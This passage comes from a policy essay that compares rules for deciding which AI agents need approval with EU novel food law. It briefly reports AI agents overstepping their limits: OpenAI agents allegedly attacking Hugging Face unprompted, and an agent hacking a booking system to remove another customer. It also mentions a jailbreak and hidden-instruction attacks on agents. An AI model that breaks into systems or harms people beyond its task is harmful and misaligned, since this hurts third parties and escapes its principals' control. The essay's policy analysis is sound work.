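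Leicht notes that product rules do not cover models that a company uses only internally, where it could lose control of them. This objection applies less to Mark and Scher's version of approval, because a training permit would cover those models before anyone could use them. It applies mainly to regimes that require approval only before sale.

### The American review of frontier models

The voluntary review that President Trump ordered on 2 June 2026 depends on what a model can do. The order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, gave officials 60 days to develop a classified process for testing models' "advanced cyber capabilities" and to set the threshold for a "covered frontier model". After consulting other officials, the director of the National Security Agency decides which models qualify.

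Officials also had to design a framework with developers. A developer can ask the government whether a model it is building meets the threshold. It can then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other "trusted partners", which the two sides choose together. Early access is partly meant to help these partners protect critical infrastructure, and the order mentions rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities among those that might use covered models for defence. An earlier draft had a 90-day window, according to the law firm Taft's summary, *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*. The White House called off a signing ceremony on 21 May over fears that the order would hurt American competitiveness.

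The order therefore defines the class by one ability, hacking. A model that was very good at defrauding pensioners but poor at hacking would fall outside it.

CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* reported that on 3 August a White House official confirmed the framework was final but gave no details. Most of what outsiders know about it comes from people who attended briefings. They told Axios, in *Scoop* (4 August 2026), that it covers closed-source models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but doesn't clearly define either term. During the review, companies would limit their own employees' access to the model, store it in a high-security environment and keep detailed logs. Officials encouraged companies to submit models that were close to release.

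Two features of this definition fit poorly with the case for capability classes. It excludes open models, whose weights anyone can download, although an open model with the same hacking skills as a closed one is just as useful to an attacker, and its developer cannot recall it. "State of the art" is also a relative standard, so it never goes out of date, but in a year a model that only matches today's leaders may escape review even if it has all the capabilities that made them worth reviewing.

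The White House had still not published its framework on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. More than 25 organisations from the left and right had just asked for its publication. They argued that secrecy helps the biggest companies, since officials had largely left smaller and open-source developers out of the preview, according to *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026). Axios' *Scoop* (9 September 2026) reported that even the companies invited to the final briefing could not scan or photograph the text, and that it contained no process for publicly reporting incidents that models cause before release, such as the Hugging Face attack. The framework remained unpublished in mid-October, and outsiders could not establish which models it covers, according to *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026).

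Keeping the tests secret prevents developers from training a model to do well or badly on them. But it also means that an AI developer has to ask the government whether its model needs review, while a food company can read the definition of a novel food and usually apply it to its own product. People in the industry told Semafor that firms outside the briefings might not volunteer for review because they knew too little about it.

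Several critics think the review is not really voluntary. According to the Foundation for American Innovation's essay *What Should Be Done* (2026), by late June the administration had revoked public access to Anthropic's model Fable over security fears, and OpenAI appeared to be limiting GPT-5.6 to a small set of American companies at the government's request. The essay describes the result as de facto licensing. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* objected that the Fable decision relied on export control law and followed no formal testing process or agreed threshold. The decision apparently began with a report from Amazon of a jailbreak, a way around a model's safeguards. If that account is right, officials restricted a model for what it could do without first deciding what level of capability would justify a restriction.

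Just Security pointed out after the signing that making the review compulsory would need existing statutory authority or a new law. The administration has kept to voluntary measures. At the end of September, six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed a pact with the White House promising independent audits and stronger internal controls. Duball's headline, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, fairly describes the pact's legal force.

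### When the measure drifts from the risk

The main objection to capability classes is that a regulator can't measure danger directly. It has to use a measurable proxy that tends to go along with danger but may not match it in every case. Other laws have the same problem. European GMO law is based on the technique used to make an organism, which is only a rough guide to what the organism is like. French labour law imposes many duties on firms once they have 50 employees, and France has far more firms with 49 employees than with 50.

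Technical change can make a proxy stop tracking the risk even when no one is trying to evade the law, and developers can also cause this on purpose. Both problems came up in late 2026, when OpenAI and Anthropic discussed a measure called perplexity.

Language models process text in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and learn by predicting the next one. Perplexity measures how well they do this on text they haven't seen, and a lower score is better. To calculate it, a tester averages the logarithms of the probabilities the model gave to the tokens that actually came next, reverses the sign to get the log-perplexity, and exponentiates the result. A model that gave every correct token a probability of one half would have a perplexity of 2, as if it were always choosing between two equally likely options.

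On 22 November, Pachocki (2026) proposed in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that this number be used to compare developers and inform shared safety standards. Pachocki argues that surprising new abilities emerge mainly when models get better at prediction, so a limit based on prediction might catch dangers that nobody yet knows how to test for. Developers would agree on "common limits", based on perplexity and other measurements, and not cross them until they had reached some milestone in understanding and monitoring AI, such as a successor to today's monitors that read a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble. Eight days later, OpenAI's leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people in the company's *People must remain in control of the future*. Constantin (2026) explained in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter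 than people AI can get* that, under their plan, companies would need safeguards in place before each step up. These would be commitments among companies, but a regulator that wanted to put a single number in a law would face the same questions.

A limit on perplexity would have an advantage over a limit on compute because it would account for more efficient training methods, which lower perplexity without using more compute. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a METR employee who prefers perplexity to compute alone for this reason.

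A limit can also become outdated quickly. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, analysed OpenAI's figures for 13 models, all tested on the same sample of the company's own code. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after February 2026. If a legislature had set a limit in January 2026 at a log-perplexity 0.1 below that of the best existing model, developers would have needed about four and a half years to reach it on the old trend, but less than eight months at the new rate.

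Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's figures, offered to work on shared measures, and called perplexity an excellent research tool. But he thought that, as the basis for a limit, it missed much of what makes models capable, was easy to game, and would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which a model improves by attempting tasks and getting feedback. Perplexity is measured before that stage begins, so a company could stop the first stage just short of the limit and teach the model the rest afterwards. The limit might then change how companies build dangerous models without reducing the number they build.

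In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov estimated how much ability perplexity misses by comparing open models on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Among models with the same perplexity, scores still rose about 52 per cent as fast as those of the best open models overall, with a plausible range of 35 to 75 per cent. If the same held for the leading companies, a cap on perplexity could at most halve the speed of progress. Ivanov doubts the figure would carry over exactly, especially once a cap gave companies a reason to put all their effort into the later stages.

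Different companies' scores are also hard to compare. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, notes that Anthropic's models split text into more tokens than OpenAI's. Suppose two models predict a page equally well, each with a total error of 130 units. If one splits the page into 130 tokens and the other into 200, their average errors per token are 1.0 and 0.65, so the second looks much closer to a limit. Testers can fix this by measuring error per character instead. But they would also need a shared text that no developer had trained on, and they couldn't use OpenAI's private code because its rivals have no access to it.

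Defenders of capability thresholds accept much of this criticism but reply that nobody needs to rely on one number. Pachocki's proposal mentions other measurements and a series of limits. The AI Act takes a similar approach to compute. A developer above 10^25 operations can argue that its model does not pose systemic risk, and the Commission can designate a model below the line on other grounds. The Commission can also change the threshold without a new act of Parliament, which it cannot do with the 1997 date in novel food law.

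A law that uses several measures must say how they combine. If exceeding any one of them is enough to require approval, more harmless agents will need it. If an agent must exceed them all, a developer can avoid approval by staying below whichever limit is easiest to stay under. Using the measures in sequence would reduce both problems. Compute, which a developer knows in advance, could determine which models must take dangerous-capability tests, and the results could determine which need approval. A small model that is unusually good at hacking would still avoid testing unless the authority could call it in for review.

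Frequent revision also creates a problem under an approval regime. Training a leading model is expensive and takes months, and if the threshold moved in the meantime, a product that its developer expected to sell freely could become one it is not allowed to sell at all. Mark and Scher's doubts about speed also apply here, because an agency that had to consult the public and defend each change in court might always set limits based on the previous year's models. Congress could let the agency skip some of those steps, but that would give it more of the discretion that critics of the American review already dislike.

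## The case against requiring approval in advance

A regulator that requires approval has to decide in advance which agents are too risky to sell without permission, whether it classifies them by use or by ability. Opponents think no regulator can do this well enough to justify banning agents it has not yet examined. Most of them still want rules, but they would base them on harm, firms or particular actions, and let agents go on sale without prior approval.

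One argument against requiring approval is that nobody can foresee what people will do with a general-purpose agent. Gardhouse and colleagues point out that an agent's risks often emerge only when someone puts it in a new setting or gives it new powers. They mean this as a criticism of the AI Act's classes, and do not conclude that regulators should stop trying. Opponents of approval go further and argue that if the provider cannot foresee the uses, an authority working from the provider's application probably can't either, so it will delay harmless uses and approve agents whose harmful uses nobody has imagined.

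Rules also outlast the technology they were written for. *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (2026) argues that rules and practices against bots, designed for an earlier kind of software, now obstruct agents acting on people's behalf. A rule against automated purchases may stop a program that buys 400 concert tickets for resale, but it also stops an agent that buys two for its owner. A definition of which agents need approval, written to fit today's agents, could become outdated in the same way.

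Opponents add that approval favours large firms, which can more easily bear the cost and delay. Hacker and Holweg (2026), in *A pragmatic approach to regulating AI agents*, have a similar worry about a milder measure, a new class of AI Act duties for widely used "base agents". They argue that these duties would especially burden the many small companies that build agents on models bought from others. They also see no major urgency for the new class, since they think most of the risk comes from the underlying model, which the Act already covers. For agents in high-risk uses, however, they want a mandatory oversight schedule with minimum intervals between reviews.

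In its *Response to call for views* (2025), the banking trade body UK Finance asked regulators to explore how existing rules apply to agents instead of writing new rules or guidance. Its members already work in a heavily regulated industry.

Desai (2026), a law professor writing with the computer scientist Mark Riedl, puts more trust in engineering than in new law. An agent that uses an online shop can only send requests, and the shop's server decides which to accept. The server can refuse a forbidden request, whereas the law usually punishes a human agent afterwards. But this works only if the agent can't exploit a flaw in the server. According to Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026), an Australian wanted a place in a fitness class that was already full and told his agent to find one. The agent allegedly broke into the booking software and removed another customer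 to make room.

### Resilience instead of restrictions

Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, computer scientists at Princeton, have made the fullest argument against release approvals. In their 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, *AI as Normal Technology*, they compared AI to electricity and the internet, and warned that drastic measures against a hypothetical superintelligence would do harm if AI turned out to be a similar technology. They discussed restrictions on releasing models in another essay for the institute, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, written shortly before President Trump's June 2026 order.

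The journalist Derek Thompson thinks AI is unlike earlier technologies because even its developers do not know what abilities will emerge. He therefore wants models checked before release, and he concludes that governments should be able to stop companies from selling products that are too dangerous. Critics of approval who replied to him doubt, because of the same unpredictability, that the check would find much.

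Kapoor and Narayanan compare restrictions on AI with the effort to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. That effort was costly but partly enforceable, because a bomb needs enriched uranium, which is hard to get. AI has no such bottleneck, since its core techniques are well known and open models are only months behind the best closed ones. A government that wanted to keep dangerous abilities out of circulation would have to restrict open models as well, then perhaps online access to capable models and the publication of research. Kapoor and Narayanan ask supporters of approval where they would stop. They also fear that a country relying on this single barrier would neglect its other defences, and suffer more when cheaper training methods broke it.

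Some critics of advance approval prefer to rely on resilience, the capacity to withstand harm and recover from it. Against hacking, this would mean using AI to find security holes in schools, hospitals and power grids, and paying outsiders who report such holes. Against biological attacks, it would mean screening orders for synthetic DNA and tracking dangerous materials. Resilience is the only alternative to approval that avoids the boundary problem completely, because none of these measures requires a definition of an AI agent. Closing a security hole in a hospital stops anyone who would have used it, whether a person or an agent.

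The argument for relying on resilience is much weaker when harm arrives before the defences do. Kapoor and Narayanan admit that American government is bad at the patient, coordinated work that resilience needs, and that attackers had the advantage for a while when the internet was new. They are somewhat reassured that automated tools have found software flaws on a superhuman scale for years without restrictions being needed. But a person usually still had to turn the flaws those tools found into attacks. About two months after their essay, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face without anyone telling them to.

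They do accept some restrictions. They describe export controls on chips as a modest step, and think that voluntary testing before release, done well, could give defenders time to prepare. If open models are only months behind, approval might gain only months, but that can be long enough to fix a known flaw.

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan set out a broader programme. They expect AI to keep improving quickly but think the speed of human and organisational change will limit its effects. They criticise both those who rely mainly on slowing AI down and those who treat existing professions and procedures as fixed. In medicine, for example, if clinical trials hold up new drugs, they ask whether testing could be made faster and more efficient. On that view, the answer to a slow approval authority might be to reform it rather than do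 without one.

### Liability after harm

Under a liability system, nobody needs permission to sell an agent, but the companies behind it may have to compensate people it harms. Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)* explains that advocates hope liability will start a "race to the top" on safety. One dispute is whether liability should be strict or based on negligence. Under either standard, the person who lost a place in the Australian fitness class would have to show that the agent caused the loss. Under negligence, they would also have to show that a company had failed to take reasonable precautions.

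Lawmakers have closed some gaps in liability law. Since January 2026, California's AB 316 has barred defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which Nannini and colleagues apply to agents, makes manufacturers strictly liable for defective software, including AI, sold from 9 December 2026. The directive covers injuries and damaged property but not discrimination or purely financial loss, so a job applicant whom an agent unfairly rejected would have to rely on another law.

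Rossini (2026), in *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?*, argues that important gaps remain, especially for the developers of AI models. A developer may be several contracts away from the victim. One company trains the model, another builds an agent on it, a third deploys the agent, and a customer gives it instructions. Britain's digital regulators call this the "many hands problem", according to Digital Watch's *The future of agentic AI*. Srinivasan (2026) notes that even AB 316 is written for a simple chain from developer to user, which doesn't hold when several companies' agents interact. Srinivasan wants lawmakers to require systems for tracing what each agent did.

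Liability also gives weak incentives to a firm that cannot pay for the harm it causes. Suppose a precaution costing €100,000 a year would cut the annual chance of a €50 million disaster from 2 per cent to 1 per cent. It would prevent an expected €500,000 of harm a year, so it is well worth the cost. But a start-up with €2 million in assets can lose no more than that, so the precaution would save it only an expected €20,000 a year, and it would lose money by taking it.

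A government could require such firms to carry insurance so that victims get paid, and the insurer might demand precautions. But insurance can also make a firm less careful, because the insurer pays for the harm. *Acting with AI* (2026) therefore proposes that liability depend partly on verifying that the agent respected its constraints. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) adds that insurers can influence only harms for which developers are legally liable. Neither liability nor insurance can bring back someone who has died or make leaked medical records private again.

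Ordinary negligence law applies to everyone, so it doesn't need to define a class of agents. Stricter rules do, because few legislators would impose strict liability or compulsory insurance for every program that sends an email. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act, as the think tank interface describes it, shifts liability from a car's occupant to its manufacturer or software developer once the vehicle reaches certain levels of autonomy, so someone has to define those levels. *Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents* (2025) proposes that insurers price cover by how much agency an agent has, which would also require someone to define the levels.

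### Registration and notification

Instead of requiring approval, the law could require a company to notify an authority about its agent, without having to wait for an answer. The AI Act already requires this of the developers of the largest models. With registration, the authority knows whom to contact when something goes wrong and can warn everyone who uses a faulty agent. A stronger version would give the authority a fixed period to object, as EU law does for traditional foods from outside the EU. This is close to approval, except that the company can go ahead if the authority doesn't object.

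*The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* proposes disclosure at the point of use. An agent would tell each website whom it acts for and why. In return, platforms would disclose how they treat agents and justify any restrictions by citing concrete or reasonably expected harm. This would help honest users, but a fraudster's agent would lie in its disclosures.

Registration also needs classes, because a company has to know whether it must register. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act avoids some of the difficulty by covering only large developers. Gardhouse and colleagues object that this may miss very capable agents from smaller companies. But a company that misjudges whether it must register can correct the mistake by filing late.

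### Licensing the firm

Regulators could also license the company and leave it free to change its agents. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), Britain's financial regulator, authorises firms to carry out particular activities, such as arranging loans or giving financial advice. The FCA's *Our approach to Agentic AI* (24 November 2026) explains what the regulator expects when agents do this work.

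Banks and other authorised firms, and their senior managers, remain responsible for an agent even if they buy it from someone else. Albu (2026), in *FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services*, reports that firms must show they understand how much autonomy a system has, what risks it creates and how to control them, including in a crisis. They also have to prepare for customers who send their own agents. A bank should work out how to recognise an agent, what its owner has allowed it to do, and whether to accept a payment it orders.

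Technology companies and social media platforms have to check what their agents do, because they may need authorisation for payment services, financial promotions, credit broking or advice. Calling themselves technology providers does not exempt them. The FCA also expects AI providers to give clear disclaimers about the limits of their models' financial information and advice, and to back them with safeguards.

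Once a regulator has authorised a firm, the firm can update its agent every week without a new application, which removes much of the delay that makes product approval unattractive for software. The regulator can also require the firm to hold capital or insurance before it starts, so that it can pay for mistakes. But a start-up still needs permission before it can trade. Licensing a firm also doesn't test its agent, so a well-run bank could still release one that emptied its customers' accounts.

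Licensing by activity also classifies agents by use, and the FCA's boundary is already in dispute. Business Quarter's *FCA sets expectations for agentic AI* (2026) notes that an app that only presents financial information may need authorisation after it gains new functions. Stan's *UK finance watchdog warns AI agent builders they may need a licence* (2026) draws the line where an agent stops informing and starts acting, but advice can require authorisation even if the adviser never handles the money.

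The FCA does not count what a general-purpose AI tells its users as regulated advice. Fatchett, in *Is the FCA ignoring an obvious breach of the regulatory perimeter?*, thinks this view deserves serious scrutiny. Sheldon Mills, who led the FCA's review of AI in retail finance, has asked the government to examine whether the use of models like ChatGPT and Claude should come under the rules, according to PYMNTS's *FCA Seeks More AI Regulation as Agents Take Over Finance*. Aveni's *Does agentic AI count as regulated advice?* lists the tests that the review wants re-examined. One is whether a general-purpose AI gives advice "by way of business", a phrase that predates companies selling one subscription that covers both creative writing and pension questions.

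### Limits on individual actions

The narrowest alternative restricts what an agent can do, whoever made it. The law firm Pinsent Masons expects that regulators may split payment authorisation into two stages. A user might give a shopping agent a budget of £100, and a later check would show whether each purchase stayed within it. The FCA's consumer guidance describes a similar choice between approving each transaction and setting limits in advance.

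Hacker and Holweg propose two such limits for contracts. The first is a statutory list of deals that AI agents may not conclude, or may conclude only with extra safeguards. German law already prevents a company's human general agent from selling the whole business or its land. The list for AI might cover sales of core assets, changes to a company's structure, and commitments above a value that depends on the sector, such as €1 million. It would protect a company if, for example, an attacker tricked its agent with instructions hidden in a document.

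For everything else, Hacker and Holweg suggest a "traffic light" system. A company would choose a standard grade of authority for its agent without needing a public body's approval. A colour would show the grade to people, and a machine-readable certificate would show it to other agents. If the company had privately given the agent a lower spending limit, contracts that exceeded it would still bind the company unless the other side knew or should have known of the limit.

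One example is Air Canada, whose chatbot gave a customer wrong information about fares for bereaved travellers. A Canadian tribunal held the airline liable. Under the traffic light scheme, the chatbot could have signalled that it had authority to sell ordinary tickets but not to grant discounts, and any promise of a discount would have been void. That gives companies a reason to use the scheme, but it moves the risk of a chatbot's mistakes onto customers, who may not know what the colour means.

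These limits affect which contracts are valid, so they do little about an agent that hacks a booking system or deletes a database. Even when a contract is void, the money may be unrecoverable if a fraudster has already spent it. The limits also require defining classes, but of actions instead of agents. Some are easy to apply, such as those based on price or on the sale of land, which lawyers have long known how to identify. "Core assets" is vaguer, and a threshold gives people a reason to split their deals. An agent that places twelve orders of €90,000 commits its owner to €1.08 million without crossing a €1 million limit, unless the law adds the orders together.

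## Deciding what is a novel food

A trigger based on history is attractive because a company can't change what Europeans ate in 1996 by redesigning or relabelling a food. A limit on contract size is easier to avoid, since a company can split a large contract into smaller ones. But using history as the trigger requires someone to find out what people ate and decide whether it was the same food as the one on sale now.

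### A date, a quantity and ten categories

The European Union's 2015 regulation kept the cutoff date of 15 May 1997 for continuity, and it counts earlier consumption in countries that joined the EU later. Food eaten in Poland in 1996 therefore counts, although Poland joined only in 2004. Consumption that began in 1998 does not count, however widespread it has become.

The regulation does not define "a significant degree" by tonnage, number of consumers or any other measure. The form for requesting a status ruling, in the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2018/456* (2018), has separate questions about consumption across the Union, in one member state, and only regionally or on a small local scale, but it doesn't indicate how much is enough at any of these levels. *Novel foods*, a guide on Northern Ireland's official business website, gives a looser test, under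 which commercial sale in one member state before the cutoff date exempts a food from the law. Taken literally, this would mean that sales in a single shop could exempt a food throughout the Union, and the word "significant" would add nothing.

A food's history may also cover only some uses. Some plant extracts were on sale before 1997 only as capsules or tablets. Companies may keep selling these as food supplements, but any other use is novel. The earliest published ruling under the current law, in July 2018, allowed companies to sell the Chilean maqui berry in capsules but required approval to put it in juice. Even a trigger based on history therefore depends partly on what the product is for.

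A food without enough history of consumption is novel only if it also falls into at least one of ten categories. Most of the examples below come from rulings on whether a food is novel.

| Category | Main condition or exception | Example |
|---|---|---|
| New molecular structure | No food in the Union contained it before the date | Nicotinamide mononucleotide, a compound related to vitamin B3 |
| Microorganisms, fungi or algae | None | Powdered reishi mycelium, the threads from which the mushroom grows |
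| Minerals | None | Mumijo, a tarry substance found on rocks (possibly a plant food instead) |
| Plants | Exempt with a history of safe use, if growers propagate them traditionally or new methods leave the food much the same | Pili nuts |
| Animals | Exempt with a history of safe use and traditional breeding | A product made from the hard tissue of chickens |
| Cell or tissue culture | None | Cultivated meat |
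| New production process | It must significantly change the food | Wine treated with a high dose of ultraviolet light |
| Engineered nanomaterials | Roughly, particles of 100 nanometres or less | No published ruling |
| Vitamins, minerals and similar substances | Only if they come from a new process of that kind or contain nanomaterials | Benfotiamine, a form of vitamin B1 |
| Foods used only in supplements before the date | Only when companies use them in other foods | An extract of marigold (possibly a plant food instead) |

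These categories cover nearly all food, since it almost always comes from a plant, an animal, a fungus, a microbe or a mineral. The exceptions do the most to limit which foods count as novel. For plants and animals, the exception requires a history of safe use in the Union, so the company has to return to the question it started with.

Authorities do not always place the same food in the same category. They put quercetin from the tree *Dimorphandra mollis* in the category for fungi and microorganisms in 2021 and in the one for plants in 2025. One ruling, on silicon-enriched spirulina, names three categories. This made no difference to these products, because a food needs to fit only one category, but it suggests that the cutoff date mostly determines which foods count as novel.

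### Proving what people ate

The company has to supply the evidence, though member states can add what they know. FoodChain ID, which advises food companies, mentions sales statistics and invoices as suitable documents. A company that lacks them can ask competitors or a trade federation. Few businesses keep invoices for almost thirty years, so the test gets harder to pass over time for the same food.

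The company must also show that the old food and the new one match. It has to describe the ingredients, the dose and the production process, and for an extract, state whether people would take in more of any component than from the source. In 2022, for example, an authority classed a product made of olive polyphenols as novel, even though Europeans have long eaten olives.

A company that accuses a rival of selling a novel food illegally rarely knows how the rival makes the product. According to a legal commentary on JD Supra, the accuser had to describe the process in detail and could hardly ever win until the Court of Appeal in Frankfurt ruled on a ginkgo extract. The court told the manufacturer to disclose its process. The manufacturer refused, so the court treated the extract as novel and barred its sale without approval.

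Just Food reported on a dispute under the old law about Man-Koso, a German company's health food with more than 50 fermented plant ingredients, including burdock and lotus roots. The Court of Justice held that the safe history of every ingredient did not exempt the finished product from the novel food rules, and that safety records from outside Europe did not either. Under the 2015 regulation, a new recipe that uses only ordinary ingredients, such as a new cake, is not novel. Fermenting 50 plants together is a harder case because it can produce substances that none of them contained.

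The food law scholar Monaco (2024) argues in *The Role of Heuristics and Biases in the Choice of Risk Triggers* that novelty is a poor trigger for approval because it does not imply danger. According to Monaco, European law treats novelty as a risk factor partly because consumers distrust unfamiliar food, and too many products need approval as a result. Singapore counts consumption anywhere in the world when deciding whether a food is novel. Australia and New Zealand require approval for a food without a local history of consumption only if it needs a safety assessment, which they judge by specific indicators.

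Novelty can be a reasonable guide to which foods nobody has examined, even though Monaco is right that a new food may be harmless. An authority can't know which of those foods are harmless until it looks. A long history of use is also weaker evidence of safety than it seems. People would notice if a root poisoned them within the hour, but they might eat something for centuries without connecting it to an illness that took decades to develop. The Australian approach deals with some of Monaco's objection, but somebody has to make a rough judgement of safety before deciding whether a full assessment is necessary.

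### Asking for a ruling

A company that asks a member state for a status ruling under Article 4 of the regulation must send a technical file. If it plans to launch in several countries at once, it applies to only one of them. The national authority first checks that the file is complete, and the Commission's rules set no fixed number of days for this check. The authority then has four months to decide, and can take up to four more if it gives a reason. It may consult other member states and ask the company for more information, but asking the company doesn't by itself pause the deadline. If the authority doesn't reply, the rules don't count that as a favourable answer.

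The authority can find the food novel, not novel, or novel except when used in food supplements. It must give reasons and, for a novel food, name the most suitable category. The Commission then publishes the outcome.

Between July 2018 and December 2025 the European Commission published about 175 rulings, or roughly two a month. About 80 found the food novel, about 70 found it not novel, and 23 allowed it only in supplements. These figures leave out requests that authorities rejected as incomplete or that companies withdrew. They also cover only foods whose status somebody doubted, so they can't show how many foods on the market are novel. But the nearly even split suggests that the status of these foods really was in doubt.

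Many of the rulings draw fine distinctions. Rulings on 26 September 2023 classed young shoots of wheat and sunflower as not novel, but those of rye and oats as novel. Wine treated with ultraviolet light is not novel at doses up to 3 kilojoules per litre, but a separate ruling for doses up to 6 found it novel. One strain of the fungus *Fusarium venenatum* is an established food, while another needs approval. Powdered extracts of reishi, shiitake, maitake and lion's mane mushrooms are not novel if they come from the part people pick, but powdered mycelium from the same four species is novel.

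There may be a good reason for each of these. Somebody presumably found evidence that Europeans ate wheatgrass before 1997 and too little evidence that they ate ryegrass. But a company could not have worked out the answer by looking at the two plants, and the difference may depend more on which sellers kept records than on which grass people ate.

Britain provides a rough check on whether different authorities reach the same answer, because it has made its own rulings since leaving the EU's system. An agreement it signed with the EU on 20 November 2026 may change its food rules. The Food Standards Agency's *Outcomes on novel food consultations* lists five completed rulings, on lentil protein, monk fruit decoctions, a whey protein concentrate, and mushrooms enriched with selenium or vitamin B12. Britain found none of the five foods novel, and the EU's list has the same answer for each. Britain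 ruled first on three of them. This is encouraging, but five cases are very few, and the companies may have sent both authorities the same evidence.

Rulings can also affect companies that took no part in them. In FoodNavigator-LATAM's *Consultation process contributes to new 2019 EU novel food regulation* (2019), Bucchini, a critic of the procedure, describes several companies selling a substance that they all assume is not novel. One of them requests a ruling but provides little data, and the authorities decide that the substance is novel. The ruling applies to all the companies, but the others may not hear of the request until it has been decided, and reversing the decision would take a great deal of work. Bucchini said that authorities normally consulted other member states but not trade groups or the public, and that in an extreme case a company might even use the procedure against its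 competitors.

### The catalogue that does not bind

Most companies start with the Novel Food Status Catalogue because looking up a food is quicker than filing a request. Ireland's food safety authority, the FSAI, describes the catalogue in *EU Novel Food Regulation* as an informal record of discussions at EU level. Its entries are based on what member states have reported about each food's history. The catalogue has five classes, according to the Finnish Food Authority's *Novel Food Status Catalogue*. Goji berries and maca, for instance, count as established foods, while purple coneflower is established as a supplement but needs approval for use in other foods.

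The Commission first circulated the catalogue internally. When it published the catalogue, a federation of health product manufacturers worried about the effect on trade, according to New Hope Network's *New fears over 'novel-food catalogue'*. The Commission said the list had no legal force, but the fear remained that an entry could make an ingredient hard to sell. That fear was reasonable, because a supermarket buyer who sees an ingredient marked as novel has little reason to study the evidence and can buy something else.

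The guide can therefore hurt companies even though it isn't binding. An entry gives them some warning, but they can't rely on a favourable one if an inspector later finds better evidence.

### Three disputes in the Court of Justice

Davitas, a German company, sold a product that EU Law Radar's *Case C-448/14, Davitas* describes as a "detox". Its only ingredient was powdered clinoptilolite, a mineral that forms from volcanic ash. The municipality of Aschaffenburg banned it as an unauthorised novel food. Davitas conceded that Europeans had not eaten clinoptilolite to a significant degree before 1997. But the 1997 novel food law had no category for minerals, so the dispute was over whether clinoptilolite belonged in the category for foods with a "new primary molecular structure". Davitas argued that the structure was not new, since the mineral had long existed in nature.

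A Bavarian court asked the Court of Justice whether "new" meant new in the world or only new as food. In November 2016 the Court decided that new as food was enough. Otherwise, it reasoned, a natural substance that nobody had ever eaten could go on sale without a safety assessment if it fitted none of the other categories.

The law firm Gowling WLG's commentary *Is Clinoptilolite classed as a 'novel food'?* argues that the ruling is wrong. A novel food has to meet two conditions, and if "new structure" means "not eaten before", the two conditions become one. The commentary also points out that the 2015 law added a category for minerals, which would have been unnecessary if the old law had already covered them, and that some countries punish violations as crimes, which is a reason to read the law narrowly. This seems to me the better reading of the old text, though the court's reading closed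 a real gap.

Four years later the same court read the same law much more literally. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Entoma SAS v Ministre de l'Économie et des Finances* (2020) concerned a French company, Entoma, that sold whole mealworms, locusts and crickets as food. In January 2016 the Paris police prefect ordered Entoma to withdraw them until it had an authorisation. Entoma replied that the 1997 law covered only "food ingredients isolated from animals", and that whole insects were not isolated ingredients. The French government thought this absurd because, in its view, a whole insect is at least as risky as its parts.

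After Entoma lost twice in the French courts, the Council of State, France's highest administrative court, referred the question to the Court of Justice, which agreed with Entoma in October 2020. The court reasoned that an ingredient is normally something that goes into a food, and that "isolated" implies extraction. The law also used the broader words "consisting of" for plants, fungi and algae, but not for animals. The judges accepted that the result might look "illogical" from a health point of view, but held that only the legislature could widen a clear text. They added that the 1997 legislature seemed to have regulated the products it expected to see on the market, and that it had not had insects in mind.

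The judgment came too late to be of much use. The 2015 law, which explicitly covers whole insects, had already applied for almost three years. Under its transitional rules, a food that had been sold lawfully because the old law did not cover it could stay on the market if someone applied for authorisation no later than 2 January 2020, nine months before the judgment. IPIFF's *Impact of the CJEU judgement on the novel food status* (2020), a briefing by the insect industry's trade body, notes that Italy, Sweden and Portugal had always treated whole insects as novel and refused to apply the transitional rules. Whether a company could sell whole insects had therefore depended on which country it was in, even though the law was meant to create a single market.

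The article *An Enlightenment on the Scope of Regulation (EC) no 258/97* (2020) criticises the judgment as inconsistent with the court's earlier rulings on the law's scope. The two cases can be reconciled, because "new" is more ambiguous than "isolated from animals". But a company reading the law in 2016 would have had trouble predicting that the court would extend one category to protect public health but refuse to extend another.

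The third dispute, *TLL The Longevity Labs* (Court of Justice of the European Union, 2023), arose under the current law. One company sued another in Graz, Austria, over flour made from buckwheat sprouts. The seeds had sprouted in a solution containing spermidine, a substance found naturally in many foods, so the flour contained a lot of it. The Graz court asked, among other questions, whether the flour was novel if Europeans had eaten only buckwheat sprout flour without the extra spermidine (Court of Justice of the European Union, 2022).

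The court ruled in May 2023 that the flour was a novel food. Jukes reproduces the reasons in *European Court of Justice*. The flour came from a plant, and nobody had shown at least 25 years of safe use by a significant number of people in any EU country. Growing the sprouts in this way did not count as a method of propagating plants, so the exception for plants did not apply. The regulation spells out the 25-year period only for foods from outside the Union, but the court applied it to foods from inside the Union too.

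The case depended on how precisely to describe a food before looking for its history of consumption. "Buckwheat flour" has a long history, but "buckwheat sprout flour with a high spermidine content" has none. Depending on how narrowly foods are described, almost all of them could be novel or hardly any. Other status rulings have found that powdered lupin sprouts enriched with iron are novel but mushrooms enriched with selenium are not. A June 2022 ruling had already found flour from spermidine-rich buckwheat seedlings novel, but under the category for new production processes, whereas the court used the one for plants.

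### The American alternative

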